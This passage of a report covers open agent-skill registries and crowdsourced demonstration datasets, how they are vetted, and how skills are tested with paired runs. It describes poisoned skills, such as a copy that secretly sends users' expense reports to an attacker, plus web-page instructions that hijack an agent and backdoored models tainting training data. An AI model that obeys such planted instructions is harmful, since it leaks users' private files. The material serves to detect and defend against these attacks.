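# Open Collections of Agent Skills and Demonstrations: Finding Incorrect, Contaminated and Poisoned Entries

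## What an open collection of agent skills is and how agents use it

An open collection of agent skills is a public library of instructions and worked examples for AI agents that accepts contributions from people unconnected to its operators. An agent is a language model that completes tasks by using tools, such as a web browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Many of these libraries consist of skills, which are reusable packages of instructions for a class of tasks. A skill is usually a text file named SKILL.md, sometimes with scripts and reference files in the same folder. Other collections hold demonstrations, also called traces or trajectories. A demonstration records a person or an agent doing a task as a sequence of observations and actions.

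An entry is a single contributed item, which can be a skill, a demonstration or a document written for agents to read. *Context for Coding Agents* presents Context Hub, whose documents are up-to-date descriptions of programming interfaces for coding agents to look up. A registry is a public site from which users or agents install skills. Examples are ClawHub, which serves the agent OpenClaw, and skills.sh, which is run by the web-hosting company Vercel. According to Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, a single command installs a skill from skills.sh, and the site supports more than a dozen agents.

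People write skills to give a general model information it lacks, such as how a particular office files its expenses or which of two database commands a team has agreed never to use. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on skills, defines a skill as four parts, S = (C, π, T, R). C is the applicability condition, a yes-or-no test of whether the skill suits the current situation and goal. π is the policy, which maps what the agent has observed and done so far to its next action. It can be plain-language instructions, code or a trained controller. T is the stopping condition. R is the interface (a name, inputs and outputs) through which an agent or another program calls the skill. This definition separates a skill from a tool, which performs one fixed operation, and from a plan, which an agent draws up for one occasion.

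### A short example

Here is a small invented skill for tidying expense reports.

```
---
name: tidy-expense-csv
description: Cleans and totals expense reports saved as CSV files.
  Use when the user asks to check, merge or add up expenses.
---

# Tidy an expense report

1. Find the columns that hold the date, amount and currency.
2. Rewrite each date as year-month-day. If the order of day
   and month is unclear, ask the user.
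3. Run scripts/total.py on the file to add up each currency.
4. Save the result under a new name and stop. Leave the
   original file as it is.

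## Example
28/11/2026, 14.50, EUR   becomes   2026-11-28, 14.50, EUR
```

The lines between the dashes are metadata. *Agent Skills*, the documentation from Anthropic, the AI company that devised the format, requires only a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. In Jiang and colleagues' terms, the description is the applicability condition, the numbered steps and the script are the policy, and step 4 contains the stopping condition. An entry can go wrong in any of these places. For example, if the description is too broad, a sound procedure will load during jobs it wasn't intended for.

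### How a skill reaches an agent at work

In context use, an agent reads the entry while working, and the model's weights (the numbers set during training) do not change. Suppose a user has installed the expense skill in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The harness is the software that connects the model to files and tools. When a session starts, it places the name and description of every installed skill in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's first message. Anthropic says this takes up about 100 tokens per skill, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

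The user asks for a total of the November expenses. The model compares this request with the descriptions, finds a match, and issues a shell command that prints SKILL.md. The body of the file enters the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time, only at this point. If the instructions refer to other files, the agent opens the ones it needs. At step 3 it runs total.py, and the script's output enters the context. The Agent Skills standard calls these stages discovery, activation and execution. Anthropic's *Introducing Agent Skills* explains that the model invokes relevant skills automatically, so the user does not have to pick one.

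With this arrangement, a folder can hold almost any amount of material, and none of it takes up space in the context window until the agent opens it. The code in total.py does not enter the context window when the agent runs it, so an agent can run a script that neither the model nor the user has read.

When a skill's script runs on the user's own computer, it has the user's permissions, so it can normally open any file the user can. Anthropic notes that a skill in Claude Code has the same network access as any other program on the machine. When developers call the model through Anthropic's API, skills run in a container that has no network connection, and they cannot install more software. The same skill is therefore far more dangerous on a user's computer than in that container, and the people who run a public registry cannot know where a given user will load it.

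### How a demonstration reaches a model

In training use, developers adjust a model's weights based on entries. They first collect runs, in which people or agents carry out tasks while software records each observation, such as a web page or the output of a command, and each action, such as a click or a line of code. A run of n steps gives a sequence o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ, aₙ. The developers then filter the runs, for example by discarding duplicates and keeping only those that ended in a correct result.

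The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Usually, the training program gives the model each sequence up to a certain point and changes the weights to make the recorded next action more probable. Formally, it increases the sum over all steps of log p(aₜ | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), where p is the probability that the model assigns to the action given everything before it. Every action that passed the filter counts as correct in this sum, including a careless step in a run that happened to end well.

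Jiang and colleagues list two research systems, AgentTuning and FireAct, that turn recorded runs or other supervised examples into trained behaviour in this way. The learned behaviour is then stored in the model's weights, which a reviewer cannot read as text. A recording can also become a skill. In Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, a successful run becomes a candidate for the agent's library of reusable code, and AppAgent extracts patterns from users' demonstrations on phone apps. A mistake carried into a skill from a recording stays in a file that someone can open and correct.

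An error in a skill affects the people whose agents load it, mostly on tasks that match its description. If a model learns an error from a demonstration during fine-tuning, the error can affect every user of that model, including people who have never heard of the collection. Once a user deletes a faulty skill, later sessions no longer load it, but this does not repair files it has already damaged or retrieve files it has sent elsewhere. Deleting a faulty demonstration does not change a model that has already trained on it, so the developer has to train the model again or correct its behaviour by other means. Errors learned from demonstrations are also harder to trace, because a model's weights do not record which example produced a behaviour, whereas a session log can include the command that opened a skill.

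A bad skill can still do more harm than a bad demonstration. A popular skill can reach more people than an obscure model, and one bad recording among many thousands may have no noticeable effect.

### Where the format came from

Anthropic introduced SKILL.md on 16 October 2025. Its article *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) used PDF forms as an example. Anthropic's model Claude could already read PDFs but had little ability to fill them in, so the skill supplied a guide to forms in a separate file and a Python script that extracted a form's fields. In the same article, Anthropic warned that a malicious skill could direct Claude to send data out or take actions the user didn't intend, and advised users to audit skills from less trusted sources before installing them.

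Within weeks, developers outside Anthropic had published thousands of skills in the format on the code-hosting site GitHub and written software to load them into competing agents, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). Anthropic released the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025. On 22 October 2026 it gave the standard, with its name, logo and web domain, to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that Anthropic had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. By then more than 70 agent platforms had adopted the standard, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain it as individuals.

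The foundation received the format but not the skills written in it, so whoever runs each collection still decides what to admit. Anthropic has proposed that the project's first roadmap include security guidance for people who write and install skills, but this guidance was still a plan when the number of published skills had reached a million. On the day it received the format, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) also took in OpenEnv, a project from the AI company Hugging Face for the environments in which developers train and evaluate agents. The foundation treats training as a separate layer from the supply of skills.

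### How many skills there are, and what they contain

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the broadest count for their benchmark, *SkillsBench*. In spring 2026, they gathered records of 2,014,000 skills: 1,773,213 from marketplaces, 234,896 directly from GitHub and similar sources, and 5,891 from partners. They removed duplicates within each group but not across groups. A skill that appears both on GitHub and in a marketplace therefore counts twice, so the number of distinct skills must be lower by an unknown amount. The project's January 2026 snapshot held about 37,000 skills.

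The busiest day in the data is 7 April 2026, with 33,692 skills counted as new. However, the dates record when someone last updated the repository (the project folder on the hosting site), not when an author wrote the skill, so a single update to a large repository could put thousands of old skills on one day. Even a much lower true peak would be far more than a small team could read. At ten minutes each, one reader would need about 5,600 hours to read 33,692 skills.

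Registry figures support this. *Agent Skills*, Jones's post for the foundation, makes clear that the million skills in Anthropic's announcement were listings on skills.sh. They accumulated in seven months, and users had installed them nearly 280 million times. Vercel had earlier reported two million installs. Anthropic advises people to use only skills that they wrote themselves or obtained from Anthropic. Taken literally, this advice rules out every open collection, so few users can be following it strictly.

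Most skills are small. Of the 767,430 that Li and colleagues could download, 59.9% contained only a SKILL.md file, and about a quarter had two to five files. The median SKILL.md was 4.8 kilobytes, roughly 1,200 tokens, though the largest complete package exceeded 1.6 gigabytes. Skills that were no longer available, including those in deleted and private repositories, may differ. If most skills overall also contain only a SKILL.md file, a scanner that examines only program files has nothing to examine in most entries, even though their text can direct an agent to delete a folder or run a command.

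The skills cover many subjects besides coding, although the format originated in a coding agent. Tools such as command-line utilities account for 22.4% of marketplace category labels, business tasks for 17.0% and general software development for 14.3%. Li and colleagues also scored skills on completeness, clarity, specificity and use of examples, with up to three points for each, and the average was 6.2 out of 12. A skill can score well and still be wrong, because the score measures only how well it is written.

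### Kinds of bad entry

An incorrect entry is wrong, outdated or unhelpful without any intent to harm. If the expense skill's author had assumed that dates always put the month first, the agent would read 3 November as 11 March and get the totals for both months wrong. An entry can also become incorrect without being edited, for example when a bank changes the layout of its export files.

Contamination is material that should not be in the collection, such as test answers, private data or unlabelled machine-written text. For example, a skill's author might include a colleague's real expense report as a sample, with the colleague's name and card number, and the skill would still work correctly.

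A poisoned entry is designed to make agents that load it or are trained on it behave badly. An attacker could copy the expense skill, add a step in which the agent secretly sends each report to the attacker's server, and publish the result under a similar name.

A vulnerable entry is written without hostile intent, but an attacker can exploit it. Suppose a skill has the agent fetch exchange rates from a web page and follow any notes it finds there, because the author wants the agent to notice corrections to the rates. Anyone who gains control of the page can then give the agent instructions, even though a reviewer who checked the skill on the day it was submitted would have found only exchange rates on the page. Anthropic specifically warns about this case because even a trustworthy skill can become unsafe when something outside it changes.

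These kinds overlap because some depend on what an entry contains and others on what its author meant. Intent is often the hardest part to establish. Suppose the expense skill ends with one more line: "If the script fails, email the file to the maintainer so that we can support its format." Either a volunteer who wants useful bug reports or a thief who made the script fail on purpose could write that. Anthropic tells reviewers to look for operations that do not match a skill's stated purpose, but this line might pass that check because software normally reports errors.

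A reviewer could test how often the script fails and look at the author's other entries. But frequent failures might mean sabotage or poor programming, and a new account might belong to a criminal or a beginner. From the text alone, the reviewer can establish only that a file of names and payments leaves the user's computer and that the skill includes no step for asking permission. That is enough to refuse the entry as it stands, but deciding whether to ask the author for a correction or ban the account would take more evidence.

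## Deciding who may contribute and what they must submit

The best time to ask a contributor for a name, a source or a test result is before publication, while the contributor still wants the entry accepted. Once users have installed the entry, the contributor may have lost interest or be unreachable. Strict submission rules produce better evidence, but they also turn people away, including some who know things that no other contributor does.

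### Accounts, interviews and pay

Contributors to ClawHub publish through accounts. According to *Publishing*, OpenClaw's guide for contributors to the registry, each release belongs to a named owner, and the software checks that the submitter has permission to publish for that owner. The name of a plugin, a code package that extends OpenClaw, can include the owner's name, so only someone with access to the @openclaw account can publish @openclaw/dronzer. This prevents one kind of impersonation, but an account name does not show who controls the account.

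Accounts let reviewers compare an author's entries and ask the author about a faulty one. Fully anonymous uploads would prevent both, though they might attract contributors such as an employee who knows how a common accounting system fails but is not allowed to speak for the company that makes it.

Fewer people contribute when they must provide more than an account. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) describes AgentNet, a dataset of 22,625 computer tasks, many of which people recorded on their own machines. Every annotator signed a consent form, so, as the paper acknowledges, the dataset has no recordings from people who understood the risks and declined. People who handle medical or legal files may be especially likely to decline, in which case their kind of work is missing too.

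Anyone can download AgentNet, but the team recruited its 634 annotators. They came from four kinds of source:

| Source | Annotators | Accepted uploads, before verification | Uploads per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students inside the project | 38 | 4,943 | 130 |
| Students at other universities | 135 | 5,168 | 38 |
| Prolific, a site for small paid jobs | 294 | 1,218 | 4 |
| Four annotation companies | 167 | 12,766 | 76 |

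Prolific supplied 46% of the annotators but only 5% of the recordings, or 1,218. That is a lot of people to instruct for so few recordings, although each may have brought different settings and habits. The counts do not show whether the Prolific annotators or the others did better work. Annotation cost about $20,000, or roughly 90 cents a task, and took six months.

Other projects hire qualified annotators. *CUA-Suite* (2026) used about 70 people from a data-labelling company, and all its annotators had technical degrees and labelling experience. The annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), who judged each step of AI models' runs, needed six months' experience of similar work and had to pass tests in English and Linux. Each worked with an experienced reviewer. An operator can enforce instructions much more easily with a team like this. But the CUA-Suite staff were all between 20 and 35, and a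 computer science graduate may not fill in an expense report the way an accounts clerk does.

Volunteers bring their own equipment and choose their own tasks. LeRobot, free software from Hugging Face for training robots, includes a shared file format for demonstrations. Cadene, Alibert and colleagues (2026), in *LeRobot*, counted more than 16,000 datasets in this format from over 2,200 contributors by September 2025. More than half of the datasets came from the SO-100 and SO-101, robot arms that cost about €225. Datasets from these two arms averaged 15 episodes (recorded attempts at a task), compared with nearly 1,600 for the Panda, an industrial-grade arm used in large research projects.

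In *MolmoAct2*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model on data that included recordings from community users and from operators working for the team. About 184 hours came from 1,222 community datasets by 377 users. The operators recorded 720 hours in two months on a standard two-armed robot, with strict limits on retries and idle time. The community recordings covered a wider range of rooms, objects and set-ups. The team gave the two sources equal weight in the first stage of robot training, which suggests that it considered them complementary.

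### Publishing first or approving first

A collection's maintainers can publish every submission and let users choose among them, as happens with the LeRobot datasets that contributors share on Hugging Face. They can also hold entries back until a program or a person approves them.

ClawHub uses programs to check a submission's name, version, files and source information. It then marks the release as pending while automated security checks run on that exact package. Until the checks pass, the release does not appear in search and nobody can install it. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out, the release stays unpublished. A registry can process many more entries this way than a team of readers could, but a security check does not establish whether a skill's advice is correct.

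Letta's *Agent Skills Wiki*, a shared repository for users of Letta Code and other agents, accepts contributions from people and agents and relies on peer review. A contributor opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can discuss before it enters the repository. The contributor is supposed to explain what problem the skill solves and how they validated it. Reviewers can then question a specific claim, such as success in three earlier projects, if they have time.

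### How SkillsBench chose its tasks

The SkillsBench project had much stricter rules. It was building a benchmark to measure how much skills help agents, so each submission was a task with skills attached. Li and colleagues built a community of 1,400 members and interviewed more than 200 prospective authors about their ideas. The project received 400 tasks from 142 contributors and kept 87 (22%).

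A submission had to contain the task's instructions and data, one or more skills, a reference solution and a set of tests. It also needed a recipe for a container, the isolated software environment where the agent would work. Every submission went through four automated gates before a maintainer read it.

One gate checked the structure of each package. The required files had to exist, the container had to build, and the settings at the top of the task file had to follow a fixed format. The format rejects unknown top-level settings, so a misspelt one produces an error instead of having no effect. This kind of check takes few resources and spares reviewers from opening packages that cannot run.

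Another check ran the reference solution, a script by the task's author that completes the task, in the container. The result had to pass all of the author's tests. This catches impossible tasks, missing data and tests that reject a correct answer, but not tests that are too lenient. If a test only checks that an output file exists, an empty file will pass as well as the reference solution. The author also writes both the solution and the tests, so a misunderstanding can appear in both. For example, an author who wrongly believed that the dates in an expense report put the month first could make the same mistake in the solution and the tests, and the solution would still pass.

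Reviewers screened instructions for machine-written text using the detector GPTZero and their own judgement. Li and colleagues banned such text because a model's wording can share the biases of the models under test and often lacks the detail of a real request. Contributors could use a language model to refine their wording if a person settled the final version. The maintainers also closed submissions with deliberate grammatical mistakes, which a contributor might add to make generated text look human. Li and colleagues describe the final set of instructions as 100% human-written, though this depends on the accuracy of the detector and the reviewers. A registry of skills has less reason for such a ban, since its users mainly need the instructions to work.

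The remaining gate rejected skills that gave away the answer to their own task.

Maintainers gave each submission that passed all four gates at least one 30-minute review. They asked whether the data was real, whether people do this kind of work in their jobs, and whether an expert would solve the task the same way the reference solution does. The skills had to be free of errors and useful for other tasks of the same type. Reviewers also ran several agents on each task with and without the skills, and rejected tasks where the skills made no measurable difference. They recorded the results in a report that recommended approving the task, asking for changes or rejecting it.

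New submissions were closed automatically if their author had several flags against earlier ones. This saves time when the same person keeps sending invented data, but it also lets reviewers' mistakes accumulate. A careful author whose style repeatedly triggers the detector could be shut out without having broken a rule. An offender could try again under another name, although interviewing each new author would make that harder.

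The 22% is an acceptance rate for benchmark tasks, not a measure of the quality of skills in general. A good skill could fail because its author had attached a toy dataset, written too many tests or chosen a task that agents already did well without help. These task problems lower the rate, but the project also raised it by vetting many of its authors and choosing skills from the top quarter on its 12-point quality score. The skills in the benchmark averaged 10.1 points, compared with 6.2 for public skills overall. The rate therefore can't be used to estimate how many skills on ClawHub or skills.sh are sound.

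The process would also be hard to scale to a large registry. Reviewing each of the 400 submissions once, for half an hour, would take 200 hours, not counting the agent runs, and large registries receive far more than 400 entries.

### Crowdsourced demonstrations

Reviewers of demonstrations often have to judge actions they cannot rerun. In *CrowdMAPS*, Song, Chandirasekar and colleagues (2026) worked with 47 people, 37 of whom had no experience with robot arms. A researcher first steered a real arm through a task while software saved the key moments. Participants then saw each moment on a web page and moved a model of the arm to another position that would also work as the next step. A typical submission took about ten seconds.

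A researcher checked every submission. The position had to fit the strategy that the researcher had used in the original recording, match the meaning of the written instruction, and be physically safe and plausible. The acceptance rates for the five tasks were:

| Task | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Insert a pole into a hole | 98% |
| Press switches | 94% |
| Sort cubes by colour | 83% |
| Pour from a cup | 66% |
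| Put a cube in a drawer | 51% |

The participants came from a single pool, so much of this variation is probably due to the tasks and the software. Inserting the pole required only one kind of judgement, whereas the drawer task had many different steps. Participants in the drawer task could also reload the page to avoid a difficult step, which left the hardest steps until the end. Some of the rejected positions may have been usable, because a grip that would have worked could still fail the strategy check.

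The accepted positions raised the average success rate from 38.7% to 74.2% when Song and colleagues trained the robots on ten positions for each key moment instead of one. The rate reached only 43.3% when random variations on the recorded action replaced the human submissions. However, the method took about one and a half times as much human time as collecting enough extra expert demonstrations to reach the same performance. Song and colleagues suggest that experienced contributors, combined votes or a trained model could take over some of the checking.

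AgentNet's rules dealt mainly with whether a task was worth recording. Wang and colleagues asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five. Reviewers rated each task as rejected, ok, good or excellent based on the clarity of its goal and the variety and complexity of the work. They also rejected recordings that contained private information. Recordings could contain mistakes, because a language model later marked wrong or unnecessary steps and the training program skipped them. This keeps useful examples of people recovering from errors, although the model may miss some wrong steps.

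Wang and colleagues do not report how many recordings their reviewers rejected. Readers cannot reliably infer it from the gap between 24,095 uploads and 22,625 released tasks, because the first figure covers only uploads the project had already accepted in some form, and the AI company Moonshot AI released only 5,000 of the recordings it had made on the Ubuntu operating system. *OSReward* (2026) does give figures for an earlier stage, before anyone records a run. Its team wrote about 1,500 task instructions, and about 800 passed screening by colleagues.

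Acceptance rates in these projects range from 22% to 98%, but the kinds of submission and the reasons for the rates differ greatly. An operator who publishes an acceptance rate should also publish the reasons for rejecting submissions, because otherwise users cannot tell whether a low rate results from strict checking or poor submissions.

Community robot datasets can have missing task descriptions and inconsistent camera names when nobody checks them first. For *SmolVLA*, Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) selected 481 of these datasets to train a small robot model. Some had the placeholder "task desc" instead of a task description, others had only "Hold" or "Up", and some had nothing. A camera labelled "laptop" could be above the robot, beside it or on its wrist. The inconsistent names made training worse, so the team sorted the cameras by hand.

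Nearly a year later, Fang and colleagues still found descriptions such as "lerobot_test" and "Test run". Both teams eventually had a vision-language model write new descriptions from sample images. LeRobot's format already had a field for descriptions, but contributors could enter anything in it. An upload form that rejected known placeholders would have taken each contributor a few extra seconds, though it could not have checked whether a plausible description matched the video.

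Fang and colleagues also removed damaged files, datasets recorded to evaluate a model, and datasets with unsuitable licences. A scoring model then rated a sample of episodes from each remaining dataset. Neither team's selection shows how common bad entries are, because a dataset could be excluded for its robot type or licence.

### What each entry should carry

The skill format requires only a name and a description, so a collection has to request anything else it wants to know. These are the most useful fields:

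| Field | What to record | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Account and a way to make contact | Comparing the author's other entries, asking for corrections |
| Source | Original project and exact revision, or the person or model that made a recording | Comparing a copy with the original, finding related entries |
| Licence | Terms for the entry and for any material copied into it | Deciding who may share it, sell it or train on it |
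| Version | Version number and digest | Confirming that users have the file that reviewers checked |
| Tools and permissions | Programs, accounts, folders and websites that it needs | Detecting behaviour that goes beyond the declaration |
| Testing | Tasks, model, harness, date and all results | Repeating the test after a model or tool changes |

A digest is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and it changes if the file changes. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub can provide digests for plugins so that OpenClaw can check what it has downloaded. The registry also automatically gives a changed skill a new version number. Without version numbers, a report that "the expense skill deletes files" might refer to any of several versions of the skill.

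For plugins, ClawHub asks for the source project and the exact revision. Publishers can also link a package to one GitHub project and one automated publishing process. ClawHub then verifies that later releases through this route came from that project and process, but malicious code in the project itself would still pass the check.

In a collection of demonstrations, the source should include who or what performed the task. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) contains 3,718 robot runs, 600 performed by people and the rest by trained models. The models failed in 2,288 runs, more than 60% of the collection. Every run is labelled with its outcome, and each model's run is also labelled with the exact version of the model. A developer can therefore leave out the failures when training a robot to imitate good runs. If one of the models later turned out to have a backdoor (bad behaviour that a particular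 cue sets off), the developer could find and remove all of that model's runs.

*AIRoA MoMa* (2026) describes a system that records the task, site, robot and outcome during each session. Later checks can compare the lengths of runs of the same task and set aside the unusual runs. The system also gives each batch its own version, so a team can leave out a faulty batch without rebuilding the rest.

Licences and revisions matter most when people combine collections. *RoboProbe* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate robot videos, lists the project, revision and licence for each of its eight source datasets. One dataset's licence prohibits commercial use and another dataset has no stated licence, so a company could not assume it may use either. One of the eight is the single-arm part of the *Rollout then Recycle* collection. If someone corrects a label there, readers can tell from the revision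 number whether RoboProbe used the older copy.

Li and colleagues' sample task header for SkillsBench lists the author's name and email address and the task's network access, but not the licence or origin of the attached skills, even though contributors could take skills from public repositories. A reviewer who found an error in a copied skill would have to search for the original before telling its author.

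Most of these fields contain whatever the contributor writes. ClawHub does not let contributors use "verified", "audited" or "official" as topic labels, because users might take them for the registry's own judgement. The checklist in OpenClaw's *Security Audits* tells users to check a skill's owner, source, version, credentials and permissions before installing it, and warns that even a good audit result is not a guarantee.

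A declaration can help even when it is incomplete or false, because a program can compare it with the rest of the entry. ClawHub looks for mismatches, such as a skill that uses an access key its description does not mention. Suppose the author of the expense skill had declared that it needs one folder and no network access. The line telling the agent to email a failed file to the maintainer would then contradict the declaration, and a program could flag it. If the author had declared the email, the check would find no mismatch, and a reviewer would have to judge the line.

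## Testing whether an entry is correct and helps

A skill can give bad advice even if its submission form is complete. Reviewers can catch some errors by reading, such as a misspelt command, but they can rarely tell from the text whether the skill will help an agent. To find out, someone has to run an agent on real tasks with and without the skill.

### The paired test

In a paired test, an agent attempts the same task with and without the skill. The tester keeps everything else the same, including the model, harness, input files and time limit, and a fixed program scores the results. For the expense skill, the task might be to total a folder of reports, and the program would compare the agent's figure with a total the tester already knows.

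An agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so testers repeat each condition. If P₀ is the pass rate without the skill and P₁ the pass rate with it, the absolute gain is

Δ = P₁ − P₀

and the normalised gain is

g = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − P₀).

Normalised gain is the share of the original failures that the skill removes. For example, when Li and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the harness OpenHands, it passed 51.5% of the time without skills and 67.3% with them, an absolute gain of 15.8 points. It failed 48.5% of the time without skills, so the normalised gain is 15.8 / 48.5, or 32.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 27.5% to 44.7%, a larger absolute gain (17.2 points) but a smaller normalised one (23.7%). Normalised gain can make a tiny improvement look impressive when the starting pass rate is high. For example, going from 98% to 99% is a normalised gain of 50%.

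### Results from SkillsBench

Li and colleagues ran the 87 tasks that passed their submission process with 18 combinations of model and harness. Each combination attempted each task three times with skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. Most of the tasks would take a specialist between one and four hours. Skills raised the average pass rate, which includes partial credit for some runs, from 33.9% to 50.5%. The share of runs that solved the whole task rose from 31.3% to 47.7%.

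All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points:

| Model and harness | Without skills | With skills | Absolute gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 31.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 41.1% | 48.2% | 7.1 | 12.1% |
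| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 4.9% |
| Average of all 18 | 33.9% | 50.5% | 16.6 | 25.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 gained seven points more from the same skills in the Claude Code harness than in OpenHands, so a test result means little without the name of the harness. Agents also differed in how often they opened the skills. GPT-5.5 in Codex opened at least one in 99.2% of runs, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so in 46.4%.

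Skills helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in mathematics (9.7) and software engineering (11.6), where models probably know more of the procedures already. In one office task, agents had to build an Excel pivot table with a program. They usually loaded the data correctly but failed to create the table. A skill with step-by-step guidance for the relevant software library raised the pass rate from 1.9% to 40.7%.

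The longest skills added almost nothing when Li and colleagues grouped tasks by the total length of their SKILL.md files. The two groups with the shortest files gained 19.0 and 21.5 points, the next group gained 14.5, and the longest gained 0.7. However, the longest group contained only five tasks, and nobody tested a short and a long skill on the same task, so differences between the tasks may account for some of the gap. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18 to 19 for tasks with fewer.

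The results also hold for newer models. The testing company Vals AI reran Li and colleagues' benchmark and, as of 19 November 2026, listed scores with skills for 36 combinations. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led with 69.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 61.6%. Vals AI displays gains for ten models, from 17.6 points for Grok 4.6 to 25.4 for MiniMax-M3. The other 26 may have gained less. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands, Vals AI measured a gain of 21.2 points, compared with 13.6 in Li and colleagues' test. Chance or different software versions could explain the difference.

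Reported scores can be too high for skills that slow an agent so much that it often exceeds the time limit. Li and colleagues counted a timed-out run as a failure only when they had no completed run to use instead. BenchFlow, which maintains the benchmark, excludes timed-out runs from its official scores. An operator testing a skill for release should count every timeout as a failure.

### How skills did harm

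Pass rates were lower with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues compared transcripts of the runs and found three ways the skills had hindered the agents.

Some skills gave a correct but much too elaborate method. For example, the skill for a task about adaptive cruise control led agents towards heavy optimisation when a simpler method would have given a valid answer. The expense skill would have the same fault if it made the agent build a database to add up ten receipts.

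Other skills replaced a better approach that the agent would have used on its own. This happened on an exam-scheduling task and a task translating Python code into Scala. The skills gave a general recipe without explaining when to ignore it, and the agents followed it.

In the remaining cases, a skill required a tool or file format that the agent could not debug. One of these tasks used Suricata, a program that detects network intrusions. When something went wrong, the agent spent its effort on the tool and never reached a correct result.

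A reviewer who only checked facts could pass all of these skills, since their methods were sound in principle. Li and colleagues suggest that skill authors state the resources a method is expected to use, the cases it does not suit and a simpler alternative. A registry could add fields for this information to its submission form.

### How many runs a test needs

The evidence that these skills did harm comes mainly from the transcripts, because the falls in pass rate are too small to prove it. Each task had 54 runs per condition (18 combinations, three attempts each). The largest fall, on the exam and Suricata tasks, was 7.4 points, or 4 runs out of 54. Even in the most lopsided case, where agents passed four times without the skill and never with it, all four passes would land in the same condition about 12% of the time if the skill had no effect. With pass rates near 50%, a difference of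 up to 19 points would be within the usual margin of error. Across 87 tasks, a few falls of 7.4 points would be likely even if no skill did harm.

Testers can work out in advance how many runs they need. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the approximate number of runs in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [P₀(1 − P₀) + P₁(1 − P₁)] / (P₀ − P₁)².

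Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% takes about 385 runs with the skill and 385 without, because the middle term is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49 and the divisor is 0.1² = 0.01. The formula treats every run as independent. A test that pairs results with and without the skill on each of many tasks can need fewer runs, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

At the average costs that Li and colleagues recorded, 770 runs would cost about $1,300 with GPT-5.5 in OpenHands and $14,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which costs $0.09 a run on Vals AI's list, they would cost about $70 if runs without the skill cost the same. Even at that price, testing all 33,692 skills dated to the busiest day in the SkillsBench data would cost about $2.3 million, not including paying people to write the tasks.

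A small test can still detect a very harmful skill, since detecting a fall in success rate from 50% to 10% takes only about 17 runs per condition. A registry could run a small test on every skill it can write a task for, and save larger tests for popular skills. It should not call a skill harmless for passing the small test, because a skill that makes one job in ten fail would usually pass.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

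Much of what people submit to a registry may be the work of a model. Li and colleagues tested whether agents could write useful skills for themselves. One session wrote skills for a task without solving it, and a new session then attempted the task with those skills. Pass rates fell below the rates without any skills:

| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written | Hand-picked |
|---|---|---|---|
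| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The falls are 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points. Some came from bad content. In a task to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan, one self-written skill included a "critical gotcha" that the file used millimetres, along with a script to convert the units. In both runs, the agent used the script without questioning it and reported a mass wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The hand-picked skill had included a warning against that assumption. The benchmark's scoring program was later changed to also accept answers based on millimetres, so the units may have been less obvious than the original test implied.

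Bad content can't explain the whole fall. Li and colleagues examined 12 transcripts from Codex and Gemini CLI, and in 10 of them the agent never opened or mentioned its self-written skills. In Claude Code, the writing session sometimes used up time that the agent needed for the task. The clearest success was misleading because the writer had seen the test environment and produced something close to an answer key.

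Later results suggest a smaller effect. In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write a skill for each of the 87 tasks before attempting it. The number of solved tasks fell from 39 to 35 with GPT-5.5 and from 35 to 30 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but rose from 32 to 34 with Claude Opus 4.8. Changes this small could be due to chance. The first version of SkillsBench reported a fall of only 1.3 points, according to the survey by Jiang and colleagues. Untested self-written skills seem to give little benefit on these tasks, but how much harm they do depends heavily on the set-up.

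Tan and colleagues also developed a way to find out why a run failed. A language model reads the transcript and labels every instruction in the skill as followed, not followed or not relevant in that run. In their example, a skill told the agent to settle a total in US dollars, but every order was in euros and the agent decided that no conversion was necessary. The instruction was correct but needed clearer wording, and without the labels a maintainer might have deleted it.

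After up to five rounds of revision guided by these labels, GPT-5.5 solved 59 tasks instead of 35. That count is inflated because each skill got several attempts at the same task and stopped at its first pass. Without the labels, the method solved 20.8% fewer of the tasks that had first failed, so the labels did help.

### Finding a useful skill among 34,000

The skills in SkillsBench scored well above the public average for quality, and each was paired with a task it suited. Users of a public registry have neither advantage. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, removed these advantages one at a time. They collected 34,198 permissively licensed skills from public repositories and tested three models on 84 of the SkillsBench tasks, running each model three times per task in each condition.

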